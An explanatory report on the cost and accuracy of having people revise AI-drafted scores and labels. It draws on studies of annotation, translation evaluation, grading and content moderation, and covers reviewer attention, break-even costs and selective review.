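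Sometimes the reviewers' own judgments need correcting. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes an attempt to relabel ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to test image recognition. On a set of difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators, the annotators looked again and in about half the cases admitted a mistake or added GPT-4o's answer to their own. They had labelled the images before seeing its answer, so it could not have influenced their original labels. It may have influenced their revisions, though, because nobody judged the disagreements without seeing it.

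The project also shows how hard it is to say what counts as a systematic error. The researchers had expected to write clear guidelines at the start and have trained staff follow them, but they had to change category names, definitions and rules during the work and then send annotators back to images they had already labelled. In the first month, an annotator might have approved a model's label that the final rules forbid.

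### When errors become rare

Reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of the errors as drafts improve, although the break-even table assumes that they go on catching half. According to the summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), research on people who monitor equipment has long found that they detect a smaller share of problems as problems become rarer and as they spend longer monitoring.

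*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggests that attention can fade quickly. People supervised an AI agent through a series of tasks, some of which contained a defect that produced no error message. They resolved 12 of 24 defects when the task came straight after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are too small for the exact rates to mean much. People were often very confident about work in which they had missed a defect, and seeing the results of the previous round didn't reduce their confidence. Those who found defects tended to spend longer on the task and pause more, whereas Beck found that time per table was the same for right and wrong judgements.

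Checking less can also be a reasonable response to better drafts. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts against lines of a company's financial statement. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours lost. Looking up all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so a full check is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewer looked up more lines when told that errors were more common. It caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. The experiment provides no direct evidence about people, but a physician with a long queue faces the same trade-off.

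A more accurate model can leave the final scores no more accurate. Suppose physicians at a hospital revise scores drafted by a language model. The model gets 20% of the scores wrong and the physicians catch 70% of those errors, so 6% of the final scores are wrong. The hospital then buys a new model that gets only 8% wrong, but the physicians check its drafts less carefully and catch only 20% of the errors, so 6.4% of the final scores are wrong. The hospital would see physicians changing far fewer drafts, as it would if the new model made almost no errors. To tell the two cases apart, it would have to plant errors among the drafts or have some answers scored by people who haven't seen the drafts.

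## What revision saves in time and money

When physicians revise a judge model's scores, the hospital pays for their time and for the model. For each answer, the two costs to compare are

cost with a draft = model fee + wage × review time

cost from scratch = wage × scoring time

Suppose a physician's time costs $1 a minute and scoring an answer from scratch takes 60 seconds, so the score costs $1.00. If reviewing a model's draft takes 50 seconds and the model's fee is one cent, the score costs about $0.84, nearly all of it for the physician's time. But model fees vary widely. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that labelling one example costs at most a quarter of a cent with a model on the researchers' own hardware, and about 36 cents with GPT-5.2 Pro. With a 36-cent fee, the reviewed score would cost about $1.19, more than a score from scratch.

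### Cost at equal accuracy

A cheaper score saves money only if it is as accurate as the one it replaces. The undiscriminating physicians in the earlier example accept 60% of the drafts unchecked from a judge that is right 75% of the time. If each physician takes 50 seconds per answer, a majority vote of three costs $2.51 and is right on 79.7% of answers, while one physician working from scratch costs $1.00 and is right on 80%. One careful physician, who accepts fewer of the wrong drafts, costs $0.84 and is right on 84.5%.

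Reviewers may change few drafts because the scores are right or because they overlook errors. *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya et al., 2026) describes a university course in which instructors graded research proposals on 36 criteria. Instructors who saw scores filled in by a model kept 88% of them. Other instructors graded without seeing the model's scores, and 77% of their scores matched the model's. The first group departed from the model about half as often as the second (12% against 23%). If the changes they didn't make would have corrected errors, any time they saved came partly from leaving those errors in place. Each instructor worked in only one condition, so the gap may also reflect differences between the instructors in the two groups.

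### Costs outside the formula

Someone has to write a rubric that a model can apply, build a screen that shows the drafts and records the changes, and train the reviewers. The hospital also needs blind scores to check whether its reviewers catch errors. Scoring from scratch also requires a rubric and training, so only the extra work is a cost of revision. Suppose that extra work takes ten hours of physicians' time, which costs $600, and the hospital buys 400 blind scores for another $400. At 16 cents saved per answer, revision pays for itself after about 6,400 answers.

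In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), two experts improved the written instructions that a model follows when it labels text. They spent 53 minutes on average when they edited the instructions directly, and 179 minutes when they answered questions in writing. One expert took three times as long as the other on the direct edits, so a project can't predict this time precisely. Practical problems add more time. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) documents trouble with file handling, datasets that were too large to process whole, and interruptions when a model reached its usage limit.

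### Less time per error, but not much less time

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested drafts on a simpler task than the one Riley and colleagues gave their translators. Annotators mark each error as minor or major, without a category, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, GEMBA, a program that uses GPT-4, marks errors first but doesn't suggest a score. The researchers chose a program that marks too many errors rather than too few, because people delete a false mark faster than they find a missed error.

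The texts were 207 English segments, averaging 18 words, each with 13 German versions. Twenty-one professional translators did the assisted work, and the researchers compared it with unassisted work that an earlier study had collected on the same texts.

| | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Time per marked error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
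| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |

The time per marked error, which is the figure given in the abstract, fell by more than half. But the buyer of an evaluation pays by the segment, and the time per segment fell by only 10%, close to the 12% and 2% that Riley and colleagues measured.

Time per marked error is the total time divided by the number of marks. GEMBA had marked 1.51 errors per segment before the translators started, and keeping a mark takes no work. A translator who read a segment for 50 seconds and changed nothing would still get credit for all of GEMBA's marks. The translators had to read the original and the translation and choose a score, so the total time hardly changed.

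The measure also depends on who does the marking. The unassisted figure of 0.45 errors per segment comes from eight bilingual annotators in *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024). A second group, of ten translators, also worked without drafts and marked 1.00 errors per segment. If both groups spent the same time on each segment, the second group's time per marked error would be less than half the first's. The published 71 seconds per error doesn't match 58 seconds divided by 0.45 errors, which is 129 seconds, so the researchers must have averaged in some other way. And since different people worked with and without drafts, the six seconds saved per segment might reflect the people more than the drafts.

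The drafts don't seem to have lowered quality. Evaluations with and without them ranked the translation systems about equally well against an expert standard. The researchers also planted nonsense phrases that GEMBA left unmarked. Translators with drafts marked 71% of these phrases, compared with 56% for translators without drafts. But translators with drafts scored the damaged text lower than the original in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% for those without.

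Zouhar and colleagues suggest a further saving, because 2,000 assisted scores ranked systems as stably as 2,500 unassisted ones. Together with the shorter time per segment, that would cut the total time by 28%. However, they measured stability by comparing part of each set of scores with the whole set. Scores revised from the same draft will look stable on that test whether or not the draft is right. The researchers also warn that their method favours systems built on the same model as the drafts. GEMBA and the assisted translators both ranked a GPT-4 translation system first.

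A more convincing saving came from leaving some segments out of human review. GEMBA found no errors in 24% of segments, and the translators added none in almost nine out of ten of those. When the researchers automatically gave such segments a score of 100, only one of the 78 comparisons between two systems changed. If these segments take as long to review as the others, skipping them cuts the average review time per segment from 52 seconds to about 40. This test slightly favors skipping, because the translators who added no errors had seen that GEMBA marked none. They had overlooked 29% of the planted nonsense phrases, and real translation errors are usually less obvious than nonsense.

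### Selective review

Selective review, the routing described earlier, can save much more than faster reviewing, because people never read the items the models seem to have got right. Labib and colleagues estimate that it cut their human work by 64%, although the models' verdicts matched human experts' only 82% of the time.

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba et al., 2026) applied the idea to answer keys. FOLIO and MALLS are datasets that pair English sentences with first-order logic formulas, and researchers use them to test whether models can translate one into the other. Two reviewers with training in logic checked 275 entries from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS and found about 42% of the formulas in each were wrong.

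The researchers then tested how much of that checking a model could have saved. The model judged each formula correct, incorrect or uncertain, and wrote a replacement unless it judged the formula correct. A reviewer would check the uncertain formulas first, then those judged incorrect, and finally those judged correct. With Gemma 4, an open model from Google, the FOLIO entries reached 90% accuracy once 20% of them had been reviewed, and the MALLS entries once 5% had. A reviewer checking the original entries in random order would have needed to review 76% to reach the same accuracy.

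Choosing which items to review explains only part of the saving. Reviewing 5 of the 100 MALLS entries can correct at most five, which would raise accuracy from 58% to 63%. Gemma's own replacements must have raised it to at least 85% before human review. A fairer comparison is with a reviewer who has Gemma write every formula from scratch and then checks the results in random order. That reviewer would need to check 61% of FOLIO and 29% of MALLS, so selection still saves a lot of review.

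The reviewer in these figures is also simulated and corrects every error. Real reviewers make mistakes. The entries that confuse a model may take people longer than average, so reviewing 20% of the entries could take well over 20% of the time needed to review them all.

The greater risk, as with Jain and colleagues' routing, is that a model can't flag an error it doesn't detect. In the best FOLIO and MALLS runs, more than 97% of the formulas that Gemma passed were right. But the researchers' published averages across all three models and all the prompts they tried imply that about one in ten of the passed formulas in these two datasets was wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) likewise argues that a model's usefulness in content moderation depends on its ability to signal its likely errors as well as on its accuracy.

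The hospital can spend a small part of the saving on checking the answers the model passed. The table is based on the earlier prices for 10,000 answers and on the assumption that doubtful answers take no longer to review than others.

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Score every answer from scratch | $10,000 |
| Revise every draft | $8,433 |
| Revise the 2,000 most doubtful drafts | $1,767 |
| The same, plus blind scores for 300 of the other answers | $2,067 |

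If the physicians find no errors in a random sample of 300 passed answers, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all passed answers are wrong. If they find several, the hospital has learned that its judge is missing errors, at a cost of $300.

### School improvement plans

*Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) compared costs for a task in education research. ("P-20" means preschool through graduate study.) Six analysts listed the topics they found in plans where Missouri school principals set out their goals. Two worked unaided, two saw a model's list of topics first, and two saw the list with a warning not to rely on it.

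The analysts who worked alone took an average of 384 seconds per plan. Those who saw the list were 1.6 seconds faster, and those who also got the warning were 126 seconds faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. With two people in each group, the margin of error was more than four minutes, so the true effect could be a large saving or a large loss of time.

The financial difference looks much larger, at about $48 per document for a human analyst and a fraction of a cent per 100 tokens (word fragments) for the model. But the researchers took the $48 from studies of a different task, removing personal details from medical notes. An analyst who charged $48 for 384 seconds would earn $450 an hour. At a dollar a minute, the same work costs $6.40. To save money in the same way, the hospital would have to do without its physicians. An analyst who reviews the model's topics still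 costs nearly as much as one who works alone, and the model's fee is extra.

Each analyst spent about 70 minutes reading the 11 plans individually and then 90 minutes in meetings to agree on a list of topics. A draft that halved the reading time would have reduced the total by only 22%.

In a second stage, the analysts assigned the agreed topics to 12 new plans. They worked at 74 words a minute alone, 71 with the model's suggestions, and 90 with suggestions and a warning. The researchers think the analysts may have worked faster in the warned condition because they relied on the suggestions despite the warning. Practice may also explain the faster pace, because the analysts did that condition last. Their agreement with the model rose from 55% alone to 73% with suggestions, so the suggestions influenced their answers without making them faster.

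### Which tasks save time

Reviewers have to read the item whether or not they see a draft. What a draft can save is the work of producing the answer:

time saved = time to produce the answer − time to check the draft − (share of drafts that are wrong × time to fix one)

Suppose the physician spends 45 of the 60 seconds reading and 15 choosing a score. Even a perfect draft that needed no checking could save only 25% of that time. If the physician also had to write a two-minute explanation, the total would be 180 seconds, with 135 spent choosing the score and writing the explanation. Suppose a draft of both takes 20 seconds to check, and one in five drafts is wrong and takes another 100 seconds to fix. The average total would then fall to 85 seconds, including the reading.

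Large savings come from tasks of the second kind. In *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications* (2026), experts outlined regions in images of materials, and correcting a program's outlines took 78% less time than drawing them. *CitiLink-Minutes* (Campos, 2026) reports that model drafts saved roughly two hours per document when students recorded details of municipal meetings, though only in a pilot that the paper doesn't describe in detail. Savings were smaller for labelling opinions in short texts. *AnnoABSA* (2026) reports a small test in which people took 24 seconds per example with a model's suggestions and 35 without. The crowdworkers who chose themes for conversations about Covid only had to tick boxes, and they took longer with suggestions.

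Better drafts also take less time to revise. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), an annotator corrected a program's grammatical analysis of medieval Latin, and the researchers retrained the program on the corrections over nine rounds. The share of words that needed correcting fell from 54% to between 14% and 18%, and the time per sentence fell from 2.57 minutes to 0.50. Some of the time saved must come from the annotator's practice. The correction rate stopped falling after the fifth round, which the researchers attribute partly to passages that allow more than one analysis.

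Good evidence on grading time is scarce. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) estimates that about 20 people need two and a half days to grade 350 exam papers, but it had no records of human grading time to compare with the model's. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 11 teaching assistants gave feedback on 1,366 economics essays. Students made better revisions when the assistants had a model's suggestions, but the four main findings don't include a saving in time. The software left the score and the final feedback blank until the assistant had reviewed each suggestion, so the design favoured careful checking over speed.

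In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people to report illegal posts and explain which law each one broke. A single suggestion from a model made people faster when it was correct, but their explanations were no better than those of people without help, and sometimes worse.

Pinterest saved much more by giving up item-by-item review. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to banned content. A model labels a daily sample of posts, and people check its accuracy on a smaller set. Pinterest estimates that this is about 15 times faster than human review and costs less than a tenth as much.
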